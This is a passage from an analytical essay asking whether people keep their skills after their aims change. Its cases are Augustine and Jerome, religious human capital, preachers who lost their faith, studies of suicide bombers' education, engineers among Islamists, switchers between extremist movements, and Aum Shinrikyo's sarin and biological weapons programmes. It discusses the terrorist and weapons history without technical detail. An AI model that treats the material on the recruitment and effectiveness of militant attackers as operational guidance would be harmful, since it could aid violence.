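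Augustine's own career is more informative, because so much of his writing survives. He was professor of rhetoric in Milan, where his duties included speeches in praise of the emperor, and he decided to become a Christian in the summer of 386. Within months he had resigned and was writing philosophical dialogues modelled on those of Cicero, the Roman orator and statesman whose prose every student of rhetoric imitated. If losing his worldly ambition had wrecked the skills it had driven him to acquire, the damage should be visible in these dialogues, but they are accomplished works.

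Augustine's own account could be used to defend the co-shaped model. In his *Confessions*, written about a decade later, he said that those first books were already in God's service but still showed the pride of the schools. He also admitted that he still enjoyed praise more than he thought he should. His literary skill may therefore have survived the winter of 386 partly because some of the old motive survived too, and we can't tell from his case what would have happened if that motive had gone completely.

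As a bishop in North Africa, Augustine preached for more than thirty years, often to people with little education. He told one congregation that he would rather have the grammarians find fault with him than have the people fail to understand. He could still tell correct Latin from incorrect, but he no longer judged a speech by its correctness. His style changed because his aim had changed, though a former colleague from Milan might have thought it had declined. He never stopped practising, so his abilities had no chance to fade from disuse.

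Jerome, who translated much of the Bible into Latin, had a harder time. In Letter 22, written in 384 to Eustochium, a young Roman woman, he recalled that he had given up home, family and good food for the sake of heaven but could not part with his library. He would fast and then read Cicero. When he turned to the Hebrew prophets, their style repelled him. Then he fell ill with a fever and dreamed that a judge asked him what he was. When Jerome answered that he was a Christian, the judge told him he was lying and was a Ciceronian, and had him flogged until he swore never to read worldly books again.

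Jerome kept quoting the pagan classics in his later writings. When his former friend Rufinus accused him of breaking his oath to stop reading them, Jerome answered that he had sworn it in a dream, and that in any case a promise about future reading could not make him forget what he had learned as a boy. Decades after his aims had changed, when he was grey and balding, he said he still often dreamed that he was a curly-haired student about to declaim before his teacher, and woke up relieved that he didn't have to give the speech.

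Jerome's skill in Latin may also have declined. In the preface to one of his commentaries on the letters of Paul, he claimed that he hadn't picked up Cicero or Virgil for more than fifteen years, and that the harsh sounds of Hebrew had spoiled the elegance of his Latin. He may have been exaggerating, since writers of the period often apologised for their style and he did so in rather elegant Latin. But if his Latin did get worse, he blamed neglect and the influence of Hebrew, not his faith.

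Augustine's and Jerome's education taught them what to enjoy as well as how to write, which the image of Egypt's gold leaves out. As a student, years before his conversion, Augustine tried reading the Bible and put it aside because it seemed unworthy of comparison with Cicero. Jerome had the same reaction after he had committed himself to a Christian life. Their taste made such a life harder for Augustine to take up and for Jerome to live by.

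### Skills that narrow the choice of a new faith

The economist Laurence Iannaccone's 1990 theory that people build up "religious human capital" makes sense of this. Corcoran (2012), in *Religious Capital as Human, Cultural, Social, and Emotional*, explains that the term covers the knowledge and skills that make religious activity more rewarding, such as knowing the prayers and following the sermon. Iannaccone also included friendships with fellow believers, though later writers usually treat those separately. People who know the service well get more out of it, so they attend more and learn more.

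*The Formation of Religious Beliefs and Preferences* (2021) traces this reasoning to the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, whose example was music. People who listen to classical music learn to appreciate it, and therefore listen to more of it later. The stock of appreciation grows in the same way as a factory's stock of machines:

*S*(next year) = (1 − *d*) × *S*(this year) + practice

Here *S* is the stock of religious capital and *d* is the share that fades each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of practice adds 1 unit to *S*, *d* is 5%, and everyone lives to 80. If a person converts, 80% of *S* would carry over to a similar faith but only 10% to a very different one.

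| Age at conversion | Stock built up | Loss on moving to a similar faith | Loss on moving to a distant faith | Years left to use the new faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 11.5 | 60 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 3.8 | 17.2 | 20 |

The theory's two main predictions about conversion are therefore that a convert loses least by moving early and by moving to something familiar. With these numbers, a 20-year-old already has two-thirds of the stock of a 60-year-old, so the older person would lose only moderately more. Much of what holds the older person back is having fewer years to rebuild it.

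The prediction about age fits the facts, but many other theories would predict the same pattern. A Pew Research Center survey, summarised in ISKCON News' *Faith in Flux* (2009), found that about half of American adults had changed religion at least once, and that most of those who changed had left their childhood faith before the age of 24. People in their late teens and early twenties also leave home, finish their education and marry, and each of these can change a person's religion even if religious capital has no effect. Barro and McCleary (2024), in *Religious Conversion across Countries*, studied only people aged 30 and over because they assumed that most conversions, and the life events that often prompt them, are complete by then.

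Evidence on similarity is more mixed. In the United States, people who switch are most likely to move between closely related denominations. Barro and McCleary looked at much larger moves, using surveys that asked people in dozens of countries which religion they grew up in and which they belong to now. The 2018 survey included 13,804 people who grew up Catholic, and this is where they ended up:

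| Current religion | Number | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 10,239 | 74.2% |
| None | 2,205 | 16.0% |
| Protestant | 651 | 4.7% |
| Other religions | 433 | 3.1% |
| Islam | 190 | 1.4% |
| Eastern religions | 55 | 0.4% |
| Orthodox | 18 | 0.1% |
| Hindu | 7 | 0.1% |
| Jewish | 6 | Under 0.1% |

Of the 1,360 who had moved to another religion, 48% had become Protestants, as the theory predicts. But ten times as many had become Muslims as had joined an Orthodox church, even though Orthodox worship is much closer than Muslim worship to Catholic worship. This is probably because few Catholics live near an Orthodox parish or marry into an Orthodox family. A bigger problem for the theory is that more people gave up religion altogether than changed to another one. Those who gave it up had little use for most of what they had learned in church, although they didn't have to learn a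 new religion either.

Corcoran raised the deeper problem that earlier researchers had rarely measured religious capital itself. They had used stand-ins, such as how long someone had belonged to a religion or how often their parents went to church. Two rival theories make the same predictions from these measures as Iannaccone's does. In one, people come to prefer whatever they are used to doing, and in the other, they adjust their beliefs to match their behaviour to avoid feeling inconsistent. Long practice strengthens the aim in both of these theories, whereas in Iannaccone's it improves the skill.

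Corcoran therefore measured religious knowledge directly. Using Canadian surveys that questioned the same people twice, five years apart, she found evidence that knowledge increases later participation, after controlling for preferences and beliefs. In a survey of Mormons, knowledge specific to their church did more to keep people in it than general religious knowledge did. It remains somewhat uncertain whether knowledge is the cause, because keen members probably study more and the controls may not fully capture their keenness. She also cites surveys in which American atheists and agnostics answered some questions about the Bible better than white Catholics and white mainline Protestants did, so people can evidently know a religion well without wanting to practise it.

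If Iannaccone is right, existing skills limit which aims a person is likely to adopt. A man who has spent forty years learning the Catholic liturgy will tend to find Buddhism unrewarding at first, and may give it up before he is good enough to enjoy it. More general abilities could instead make new aims easier to adopt. Barro and McCleary found that conversion is more common in countries where people have had more years of schooling, and they suggest that educated people find it easier to learn new ways of thinking. Educated people may also know more about the alternatives.

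This kind of influence is weaker than the one the co-shaped model needs. In the tradition of Stigler and Becker, people's basic tastes stay fixed throughout their lives, and only the difficulty of satisfying them changes. On this view, a Catholic who becomes a Methodist still wants the same rewards but has found a church that provides them better. The theory can therefore explain much about who converts without assuming that anyone's terminal aims change.

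It does, however, point to a bias in any study of converts' abilities. People whose skills would be useless in a new faith are less likely to join it, so converts are disproportionately people with skills they can still use, such as Augustine, who could preach, and Jerome, who could translate. A study of such people alone would overestimate how much skill people would keep if their aims were changed at random.

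### Preachers who stop believing

Clergy have more religious capital than almost anyone, and much of it is useful only inside their own church. A pastor who loses his faith therefore has a strong reason to stay in his job, besides his salary and house. If he stays, he is an example of someone doing the same task with a new aim.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the researcher Linda LaScola interviewed five preachers who no longer believed in God. Marginal Revolution's *Preachers who are not believers* (2010) quotes their description of a gulf between what ministers learn at seminary and what they say from the pulpit. Seminaries teach scholarship on how people wrote and altered the books of the Bible, and ministers often keep it to themselves. Many believing ministers are therefore already practised at saying less than they know. A minister who loses his faith has to hide more, but he doesn't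 have to learn how from scratch.

One of the five, whom Dennett and LaScola called Adam, described leading worship as acting. He could play the role of a believer because he still knew what to say, how to pray in public and how to lead the singing. The swappable-goal model predicts this, at least for the outward routine. But this is Adam's own account of his performance, and interviews with five people can't show whether their sermons were as good as before. A congregation's failure to notice any change is also weak evidence that the skills survived, because the preacher is trying to hide the change and his listeners have little reason to suspect it.

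The parts of the job that don't follow a script would be a harder test. A pastor at a hospital bed has to judge whether a dying woman wants to pray, talk about her children or be left alone. On the co-shaped model, caring about her soul helped make him attentive to signs of what she wants, so he might miss them once he stopped believing in souls. He could just as well notice more, because he would no longer feel obliged to steer the conversation towards God. Much also depends on which aim he has lost. If he always cared most about comforting people, and religion was his way of doing it, his terminal aim may not have changed.

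The passage from Dennett and LaScola also mentions Bart Ehrman, whose abilities are easier to follow because he publishes. Ehrman began his training at the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago, where professors had to sign a statement that the Bible contains no errors. He found that belief increasingly hard to reconcile with his own research, and he later became an agnostic. He is still a prominent scholar of the New Testament. The Greek and the knowledge of manuscripts he acquired while trying to establish the exact word of God served him just as well in showing where scribes had changed it. But he lost his faith gradually and kept working with the texts throughout, so he had years to adapt any habits that had depended on believing. His case also concerns the kind of knowledge that should survive under either model.

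Preaching would be fairly easy to test in the same way, because many churches keep recordings of their sermons. Researchers could ask former ministers when they stopped believing, then have churchgoers rate sermons from before and after without knowing which are which. But a minister may be unable to name even the year, since people in the Dutch panel who left Christianity lost their beliefs and practices before, during and after their departure. It would be better to compare sermons from well before this doubtful period with sermons from well after it, and to include sermons by colleagues of the same age who never lost their faith.

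## Do recruits to militant causes bring their skills with them?

People who join a violent movement usually take on work they have never done before, unlike a preacher who loses his faith but can stay in the same pulpit. Most recruits therefore belong in the right-hand column of the aim-by-task table. Their row depends on what they wanted before they joined, which researchers have seldom been able to find out. Researchers have instead looked at what recruits had studied and, in one well-documented conflict, at whether educated recruits failed less often.

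### Age, schooling and failure

In the five years after the second Palestinian uprising began in September 2000, suicide bombers killed 515 people in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, by the economists Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), covers 148 of the bombers, or 88% of the total, using Israeli Security Agency reports. The bombers' average age was 21, and 18% had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population.

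The economists reasoned that an organisation loses more when an important mission fails, so it should give such missions to its ablest recruits, much as an employer would. They measured a mission's importance mainly by whether its target was in a city of more than 50,000 people. Each extra year of age raised a recruit's chance of such an assignment by 4 percentage points, so a 25-year-old was 28 points more likely to get one than an 18-year-old. Schooling made no difference to the chance of being sent to a city that large, but educated recruits were 14 points less likely to be sent against military targets, which the economists considered less valuable to a terrorist group.

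Of the 148 recruits, 42 failed:

| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 42 | 106 |
| Average age | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| Went beyond high school | 7% | 23% |

In a statistical model that included both age and schooling, each extra year of age lowered the risk of failure by 5 percentage points, and higher education lowered it by 16. The education estimate is fragile because 7% of 42 is only three people. The failures also include recruits who panicked or changed their minds, so they reflect nerve and commitment as well as skill.

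Education had a weaker relationship with the number of deaths than the paper suggests. In the model for all 148 recruits, the difference between an educated and an uneducated recruit was:

extra deaths = −2.34 + 3.99 × *T*

Here *T* is 1 for a target in a large city and 0 for any other target. In large cities, the estimated gap between educated and uneducated recruits is −2.34 + 3.99 = 1.65 more people killed, or −4.68 + 5.83 = 1.15 among recruits who did not fail. Benmelech and Berrebi didn't test whether either sum differs from zero. They concluded that educated recruits killed "roughly four to six more people" in large cities, but 3.99 and 5.83 are the differences between the gap in large cities and the gap elsewhere. Outside large cities, educated recruits killed fewer people than uneducated ones, which is odd if schooling simply made them more capable.

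Organisers may have trusted older recruits more and given them missions with less risk of capture. Older recruits would then have failed less often even if they were no more capable. Benmelech and Berrebi could not rule this out, although their results were similar when they allowed for the importance of the target and its distance from the recruit's home.

If the whole difference did come from ability, it would suggest that some general knowledge and judgement remained useful in a violent cause, but it wouldn't show how much. The study compares recruits with one another and has no record of the same people before they joined. If two recruits would have scored 80 and 60 on a test of competence before joining, and each lost a quarter of their skill by joining, they would now score 60 and 45, and the first would still do better. The study also doesn't establish that the recruits' terminal aims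 changed, since a young man who grew up with the conflict may have wanted the same things since childhood.

The paper also shows how overlooking failures can skew an estimate. Berrebi had earlier found that 55% of the suicide bombers whose education he could trace had been to university or something similar, three times the later estimate. His earlier data left out recruits who had failed, and these tended to be less educated. The estimate may also have fallen because the organisers became less selective as the uprising went on.

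### Why so many engineers?

Schooling is a crude measure because it combines intelligence, family background and everything a person has learned. A degree subject gives a better idea of what someone can do. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, found that engineers were three to four times as common among university-educated violent Islamists as among university students in the same countries. They had compiled a list of 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities, but acknowledged that it did not fully represent the movement.

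Gambetta and Hertog rejected the idea that violent movements recruit engineers for their technical skills, because the groups contained far more engineers than bomb-makers. That explanation would fit the swappable-goal model well, since the movement would be using skills learned for a peaceful career to pursue a new goal. According to the Maclean's article *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, it was also the explanation engineers themselves gave most often.

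That count doesn't quite settle whether movements recruit engineers for their technical skill, since they might value engineers as planners or simply as people who finish difficult work. The comparison with other movements is more persuasive. In an earlier working paper, Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in violent left-wing groups and roughly the expected number on the violent right. Left-wing militants had uses for technical skill too. If demand for it were the main reason engineers join militant movements, left-wing groups should have recruited more of them, unless they recruited mostly through friends and few of those friends were engineers.

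Gambetta and Hertog favor an explanation that combines mindset and relative deprivation. The mindset includes a preference for order and for questions with a single right answer, and they think it suits both engineering and the more rigid kinds of religious or right-wing politics. Relative deprivation is the frustration of people who expected a better position than they got. Many Arab countries expanded their universities faster than their economies, leaving ambitious graduates without the careers they had trained for. In The Washington Post, the two researchers pointed out that engineers were not over-represented among extremists in Saudi Arabia, where they had always found good jobs. The largest group of radical graduates there had studied Islam and had poor job prospects.

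Neither mindset nor frustration explains the pattern well alone. Saudi engineers presumably had much the same mindset as Egyptian ones, so mindset can't be enough. Frustration could just as easily have driven an unemployed engineer to the revolutionary left, and it doesn't explain why engineers were also over-represented in violent Islamist groups in Western countries, where they generally had better job prospects. In their later book, *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog reported that humanities and social science graduates were prominent on the extreme left, where engineers were absent.

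This pattern favours the co-shaped model, because a militant's degree subject seems to go with the kind of cause he joined, even after allowing for the skills each cause needed. If people could attach any goal to any set of skills equally easily, we would expect little such link. A man who has spent years on problems with one correct solution may be unusually attracted to a doctrine that offers one correct way to live.

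How strongly this evidence favours the co-shaped model depends on where the mindset comes from. If engineering courses create a taste for certainty, acquiring a skill has changed what the student wants, as the model predicts. If people who already have that taste choose engineering, one earlier trait explains both the degree and the politics, and neither shaped the other. Researchers could separate these possibilities by questioning students in their first week and again at graduation. In either case, the figures measure which aims people adopt, not whether they keep their engineering skills afterwards. They don't imply that an engineer who became a Marxist guerrilla would lose those skills.

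Most of the militants on the list apparently did no technical work for their groups, unlike the scientists of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Militants who kept doing much the same work after they changed sides can help show what people do with their abilities under a new doctrine.

### From one extreme to another

Daniel Koehler, a German researcher on radicalisation, looked for people who had moved between mutually hostile extremist movements. He expected to find very few. *Switching Sides* (2020) used four well-documented German cases, but he kept finding more, and his book *From Traitor to Zealot* (2021) contains about two dozen portraits. He centred the analysis on the switchers' own accounts of their lives.

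The only rough estimate of how common such moves are comes from an American database of 2,226 extremists active between 1948 and 2019. It lists 65 of them, or 2.9%, as having followed a different ideology earlier. Of these, 25 ended up on the far right, 18 in Islamism, 17 on the far left and 5 in single-issue movements. The figure could be too high, because the database doesn't record the earlier ideology, which may have been neither extreme nor hostile to the later one. It could also be too low, because a switch that left no evidence would be counted as no switch.

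Political skills seem to have carried over easily. Jacques Doriot, a leading French communist, went on organising and persuading people after he joined the opposite side. He had run the party's youth federation and sat on a senior committee of the Communist International in Moscow before the party expelled him in 1934. Two years later he founded his own party, which he aligned with Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy. Its leaders, several of them also former communists, called themselves the "politburo". During the war he set up a newspaper and a radio station in Germany to spread Nazi propaganda among the French.

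His career resembles that of the convert who stays in the same job, and it appears to support the swappable-goal model, although nobody measured whether he became a worse organiser. His party had lost nearly all its influence by the time he died in 1945, but Germany's defeat would explain that regardless of his abilities.

Herbert Crüger moved in the other direction, from the Nazis to the communists. He became a leader in a Berlin section of the Hitler Youth in the early 1930s, followed a dissident Nazi into a breakaway group that mixed nationalism with socialism, and then joined the communists. The communist intelligence service sent him back among the Nazi stormtroopers to spread propaganda against their own movement, which he did until his arrest in 1934. He could still behave like a Nazi, just as the unbelieving preacher could still lead a service, and he now used his familiarity with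 the Nazis to work against them.

Before a switcher can use such skills, his former enemies have to accept him. Koehler thinks they do so partly because the two sides often hate some of the same people. He argues in *Betraying the Cause?*, the book's opening chapter, that this shared hostility usually provides the basis for a believable story about changing sides. A newcomer may also have to show more conviction than longer-standing members. Koehler suggests this pressure could drive switchers towards greater violence or more influential positions, and many of those he studied rose high in their new movements.

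The success of people who switched sides is weak evidence that they kept all their skill. Someone who must constantly prove his loyalty is likely to work very hard, which could hide a loss of ability. Switchers who never won anyone's trust are also less likely to have left a memoir or a court record.

### Did the militancy stay while the doctrine changed?

It is also unclear how far these people's terminal aims changed. Koehler concluded that switchers keep certain core beliefs, such as anti-Semitism or nationalism, and use them as bridges into the new movement. Most of them stayed in extremism mainly because they wanted to go on opposing the mainstream or a particular enemy. Gartenstein-Ross's *Fluidity of the Fringes* describes a similar path from neo-Nazism to militant Islamism, helped by the two movements' shared enemies. Such a retained hatred differs from an identity residual because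 the switcher still endorses it.

Beate Zschäpe and Uwe Mundlos are the clearest examples of people who may have wanted militancy more than any doctrine. Both became members of the National Socialist Underground, a German neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people. As a teenager in the East German city of Jena, Zschäpe had belonged to a left-wing punk group and joined an attack on a youth club known for its neo-Nazis. Mundlos called himself left-wing for some years, but he also drew swastikas on school blackboards when East Germany's official ideology was anti-fascism. Koehler thinks neither was a convinced leftist and both were looking for company, status, adventure and rebellion. If so, the far right was a new means to their old aims, and they belong in the top row of the table.

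That describes how they entered the far right better than it describes what Mundlos became there. By the mid-1990s he was a fully committed National Socialist who wanted to educate and harden the others. His involvement began as a way to rebel, but he had apparently come to want it for its own sake. A person could therefore start in the top row and later move to the bottom one.

A constant taste for militancy explains other switchers less well. Nedeljko Čabrinović, one of the young men who tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914, had been a socialist who argued with the anarchists visiting the printing works where he worked. He told his interrogators that their ideas had defeated him. He lost his job and his place in the socialist party because of his conversion, which is a lot to give up for someone who only wanted a fight. Crüger wrote that he had joined the Nazis out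 of a commitment to social justice and opposition to capitalism, and that he later decided communism served both better. If his memoir is accurate, militancy was a means for him, and he kept the same moral aim when he switched. But switchers have good reason to present themselves as principled, since they might otherwise look like opportunists.

Koehler's choice of cases may also make militancy look more constant than it is. Everyone in his study left one extremist movement and joined another. A neo-Nazi who lost both his doctrine and his appetite for conflict would not have joined another movement, so the study would exclude him. Even if most people who abandon an extremist doctrine also lose their taste for militancy, nearly everyone in such a study would still have it. To find out how often people lose both, researchers would have to follow everyone who left a movement, whether or not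 they joined another.

Koehler found a number of people who had moved from the far right or far left into militant Islamism, but almost no one who had moved from Islamism into another kind of extremism. This suggests that doctrine matters a good deal, because if militants cared only about conflict and treated doctrines as interchangeable, we would expect more movement in both directions.

Their motives may help explain the difference. Many who joined Islamist groups were drawn to violence and an aggressive masculinity, but they also wanted to belong to something stronger and more coherent than the movement they had left. Someone who thinks he has found such a group has little reason to leave it for a looser political one. He may also believe that he would lose his salvation by leaving, and no secular movement could replace that. Rejection probably contributes too, since a white supremacist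 group is unlikely to welcome a man from a Muslim immigrant family. But that wouldn't stop a white convert from going back or an Islamist from joining the far left.

Islamist militants do sometimes change groups. In *Why Jihadis Switch*, Chernov Hwang (2025) drew on fieldwork with eleven Islamist extremist groups in Indonesia between 2010 and 2019 to explain why members left established groups for breakaway factions. Social ties and opportunity mattered, but so did ideological affinity. These militants could take their contacts and experience to a new group without giving up the beliefs that had brought them into the movement.

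## Why did Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists fail at most of their weapons work?

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its leading members included physicists, doctors, a chemist and a virologist, and the sect put several of them to work on weapons. Unlike Doriot, who kept running a political party after he changed sides, most of these scientists took on work they had never done before. The chemical programme killed people, the biological programme apparently harmed nobody, and several more exotic projects failed.

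The scientists seem to belong with the chemist in the bottom right-hand cell of the aim-by-task table, since both their aims and their tasks had changed. They are more informative than most people in that cell because their two weapons programmes can be compared. Both programmes served the same leader and the same declared purpose, so the new faith can't by itself explain why one killed people and the other didn't.

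### From yoga school to nerve agent

The sect's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Asahara predicted an apocalypse from early on. At first he taught that his followers should avert it, later that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it.

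The violence also escalated gradually. When a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in late 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret because he feared attention from the authorities. Early the next year, members killed the dead man's best friend, who had tried to leave. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this defeat changed the sect's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

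The sect tried biological weapons first, in 1990, and returned to them in 1992 and 1993. Some birds and pets reportedly died near one release, though perhaps not because of it, and no human casualties came to light. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) examined every allegation about this work and concluded that each effort had either failed or never existed.

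The sect's sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 in Tokyo the following year, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018). Thousands more needed treatment. Even so, much of the chemical work failed. Bleek writes that the sect's attempts to assassinate individuals with other chemicals never succeeded, though Japanese courts convicted members of killing one man that way in Osaka in 1994.

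### Who did the work

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewed former members for the most detailed study of the two programmes. These are the backgrounds of five people who were important to the work:

| Member | Training | Role in the sect |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics at Osaka, then a job at Kobe Steel | Senior leader in charge of science and technology |
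| Seiichi Endo | Veterinary college at Obihiro, then virus research at Kyoto | Head of the biological programme |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry at Tsukuba | Lead chemist |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine | Asahara's doctor, who also helped to make sarin |
| Kenichi Hirose | Physics | Worked on bacteria under Endo |

Of the sect's weapons-makers, only Tsuchiya worked close to his training. He became a monk there in September 1991, more than a year after the first biological attempts. Hirose was a physicist working on bacteria under a virologist.

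Two other highly trained members, the heart surgeon Ikuo Hayashi and the physicist Toru Toyoda, are best known for carrying sarin onto the subway. Toyoda, who had studied at the University of Tokyo, also worked on weapons under Murai. The attack required neither man's professional training, so it is evidence of what they were willing to do, not of their skill.

### How they came to accept killing

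Asahara justified murder with the idea of *poa*, which in Tibetan Buddhism means moving a dying person's consciousness to a higher realm. In an April 1989 sermon, he extended it to killing, so that a spiritually advanced person could do someone a kindness by ending their life before they accumulated more bad karma. His teaching then focused increasingly on *poa* and on cutting ties with society, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

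The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had earlier studied doctors in Nazi Germany, called this "altruistic murder". In his view, members believed they were giving their victims a higher form of immortality, because they saw everyone outside the sect as so defiled (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Hirose's own account fits this. In prison, he told the documentary film-maker Tatsuya Mori that during the subway attack he kept reminding himself it was for the salvation of the world (*The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, 2018).

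A man who has to keep reminding himself of that probably still feels some of his old horror of killing. In *The Nazi Doctors*, Lifton described something similar that he called "doubling", in which a person forms a second self that does what an institution demands while the ordinary self carries on. He was writing about a different group, but he thought certain terrorists behaved in a similar way. If doubling happened in Aum, its scientists acquired new aims without losing their old ones. Radicalisation Research's *Destroying the world to save It* points out that Lifton's book about the sect concentrates on Asahara's psychology and includes little about the order of events, so it can't show when, or whether, any particular member changed.

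The sect also made it hard to refuse orders. According to Danzig and colleagues, a member named Ouchi testified that the leaders always assigned each crime to several people. Everyone who took part became a criminal, and Bleek thinks this made leaving much harder. Nakagawa became depressed after he helped murder the lawyer's family, and he spent a month in a cell with recordings of Asahara's sermons playing. Asahara ordered another man to kill a fellow member and made it clear that the man would die if he refused (Apologetics Index gives an account). That man killed to stay alive, so his crime is no evidence that he had taken on a new aim that he valued for its own sake.

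Tsuchiya looks much more like a genuine convert. A few years before the subway attack, his family confined him at a facility in Ibaraki to get him away from the sect. A former member, who persuaded more than 30 other people to leave, spent weeks there and talked to him for up to ten hours a day. Tsuchiya stayed impassive and eventually returned to the sect, according to DOAM's *Aum Shinrikyo's power of persuasion* (2015).

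Even if these men believed sincerely, there is some doubt about where they belong in the table. If Hirose really thought that killing people saved them, he may still have wanted to do good, as he always had, and have changed only his beliefs about death. He would then belong in the top row, like the banker who gave up lending. If he had come to want to serve Asahara for its own sake, he belongs in the bottom row. Mori found all six of the condemned men he interviewed gentle and good-natured, which fits the first reading, but he met them in prison years after the sect's crimes.

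### Why the chemists did better

Lack of effort doesn't explain the failures. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasised that the sect had impressive resources and dedicated, highly motivated people, and that it failed to build a biological weapon anyway. In the rough formula for performance, effort was high and so was at least the money part of resources. That leaves four main explanations, which apply unequally to the two programmes:

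| Possible cause | Biological programme | Chemical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the lead specialist's field | Wide | Narrow |
| Missing tacit knowledge | Yes | Much less |
| Haste, secrecy and the leader's whims | Yes | Yes |
| A new aim that damaged scientific habits | Possible | Possible |

The simplest explanation is that Endo was working outside his own field, and people generally do worse the further they move from theirs. Endo was a virologist. Virologists work with very different organisms from bacteriologists and learn different laboratory routines, even though the two jobs look similar to an outsider. According to Bleek, Endo had no practised skill with bacteria.

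He lacked tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained by practice that nobody can fully write down. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, presenting the first edition of his team's findings: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." By contrast, he said, an appropriately trained person can do chemistry from written instructions. The need for training means that chemistry also depends on know-how, which Tsuchiya had learned at university before he met Asahara.

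Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation, has studied this kind of knowledge more systematically. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she argues that the greatest barrier to making biological weapons is a lack of specialised know-how, because living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them. She explains that documents are not enough because scientists constantly adapt standard procedures and rarely record the changes, so a procedure usually reaches a new laboratory with a person who can demonstrate it (quoted in Lynn Eden's introduction to Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Even extensive civilian experience with biological agents doesn't easily turn into weapons expertise, according to her university's summary of an interview with her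 (George Mason University, 2024).

Both explanations concern things Endo had never learned. He had no skill with bacteria to lose, so his failure doesn't count against the swappable-goal model. It doesn't support the model either, because his skill was with viruses, and nobody seems to have compared his work on them before and after he joined Aum.

Tsuchiya is the better test because he was a firm believer and his work was close to his training. His results put only a loose limit on how much his new aim can have damaged his skill. The deaths show only that his work was good enough to kill. He might have lost a third of his ability and still been dangerous, and nobody knows how good a chemist he would have been at an ordinary company. Likewise, the absence of casualties doesn't mean that Endo's team had no ability.

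Another weakness of the comparison between the programmes is that a cause affecting both may have hurt one more. An experienced chemist can perhaps cope with an unrealistic deadline that would defeat someone still learning the work. The two tasks also differed in difficulty, if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about living organisms. So the sect's management or religion could have contributed a good deal to the biological failure, even though the chemists had the same management and religion.

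### Haste, secrecy and a leader's whims

The management was certainly bad. Danzig and colleagues describe rushed deadlines and secrecy that kept out second opinions. Asahara's interests moved from one weapon to another, and Bleek attributes the renewed biological effort of 1992 to his whims rather than to any outside event. In the autumn of 1990, the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its own weapons facilities. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

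The sect also gave authority to the wrong people. Endo owed his rank more to his religious standing and his success at raising money than to his skill as a biologist, so his programme continued despite its failures. Tsuchiya, the best-qualified specialist, had little power. When he objected to a change of method, his superiors reprimanded him.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book of the same title, that these problems are not limited to cults. She found that the success of state programmes depended heavily on how managers organised the work and on the social environment, and that the same factors held back smaller efforts, including Aum's. Secrecy is especially harmful because it restricts the spread of know-how, which is already hard to pass from person to person.

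Most of this is a loss of resources, not skill. But bad management alone probably doesn't explain a complete failure. The Soviet programme Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes had rigid planning, political interference and heavy secrecy, and its staff sometimes faked results, yet it still produced biological weapons on an enormous scale. The Soviet Union also had far more trained specialists than Aum.

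### Had they stopped thinking like scientists?

Some of the sect's behaviour is harder to blame on inexperience or a bad workplace. In 1990 its members tested some of their biological material on mice, which showed no ill effects. A member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness afterwards. The sect spread the material around Tokyo anyway. Even a first-year science student with no feel for bacteria would be expected to conclude from these results that the material probably didn't work, and to stop there.

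Some of the other projects were stranger. Bleek describes the sect's fascination with plasma guns that could atomise a human body and with mirrors several miles wide that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for writings about machines that could cause earthquakes. The sect had members with physics degrees who should have been able to judge how realistic these ideas were.

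This is the only one of the four explanations in which the new aim damaged the skill, and it would support the co-shaped model. In that model, a scientist's willingness to be proved wrong is a habit that grew out of wanting to know the truth. Someone who no longer wants the truth above all might lose the habit but still remember everything in his textbooks.

The mouse tests are weaker evidence that the scientists had lost their skill than they seem, because running them meant that at least one member of the programme still thought a claim about the material needed checking. The sect went wrong afterwards, when it didn't let the result decide what it did next. The scientists may no longer have understood what a negative result meant, or they may have understood it and gone ahead because someone had told them to. In the second case, they still had the skill but chose not to act on it.

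Tsuchiya's objection is the best evidence that critical judgement could survive in the sect. He believed firmly enough to return after weeks of argument, yet he still saw a technical problem and raised it with people who had power over him. If devotion to Asahara had destroyed a chemist's habits, the change should have been most visible in him. But Tsuchiya was also one of the main people Danzig's team interviewed, so this may be his own flattering account.

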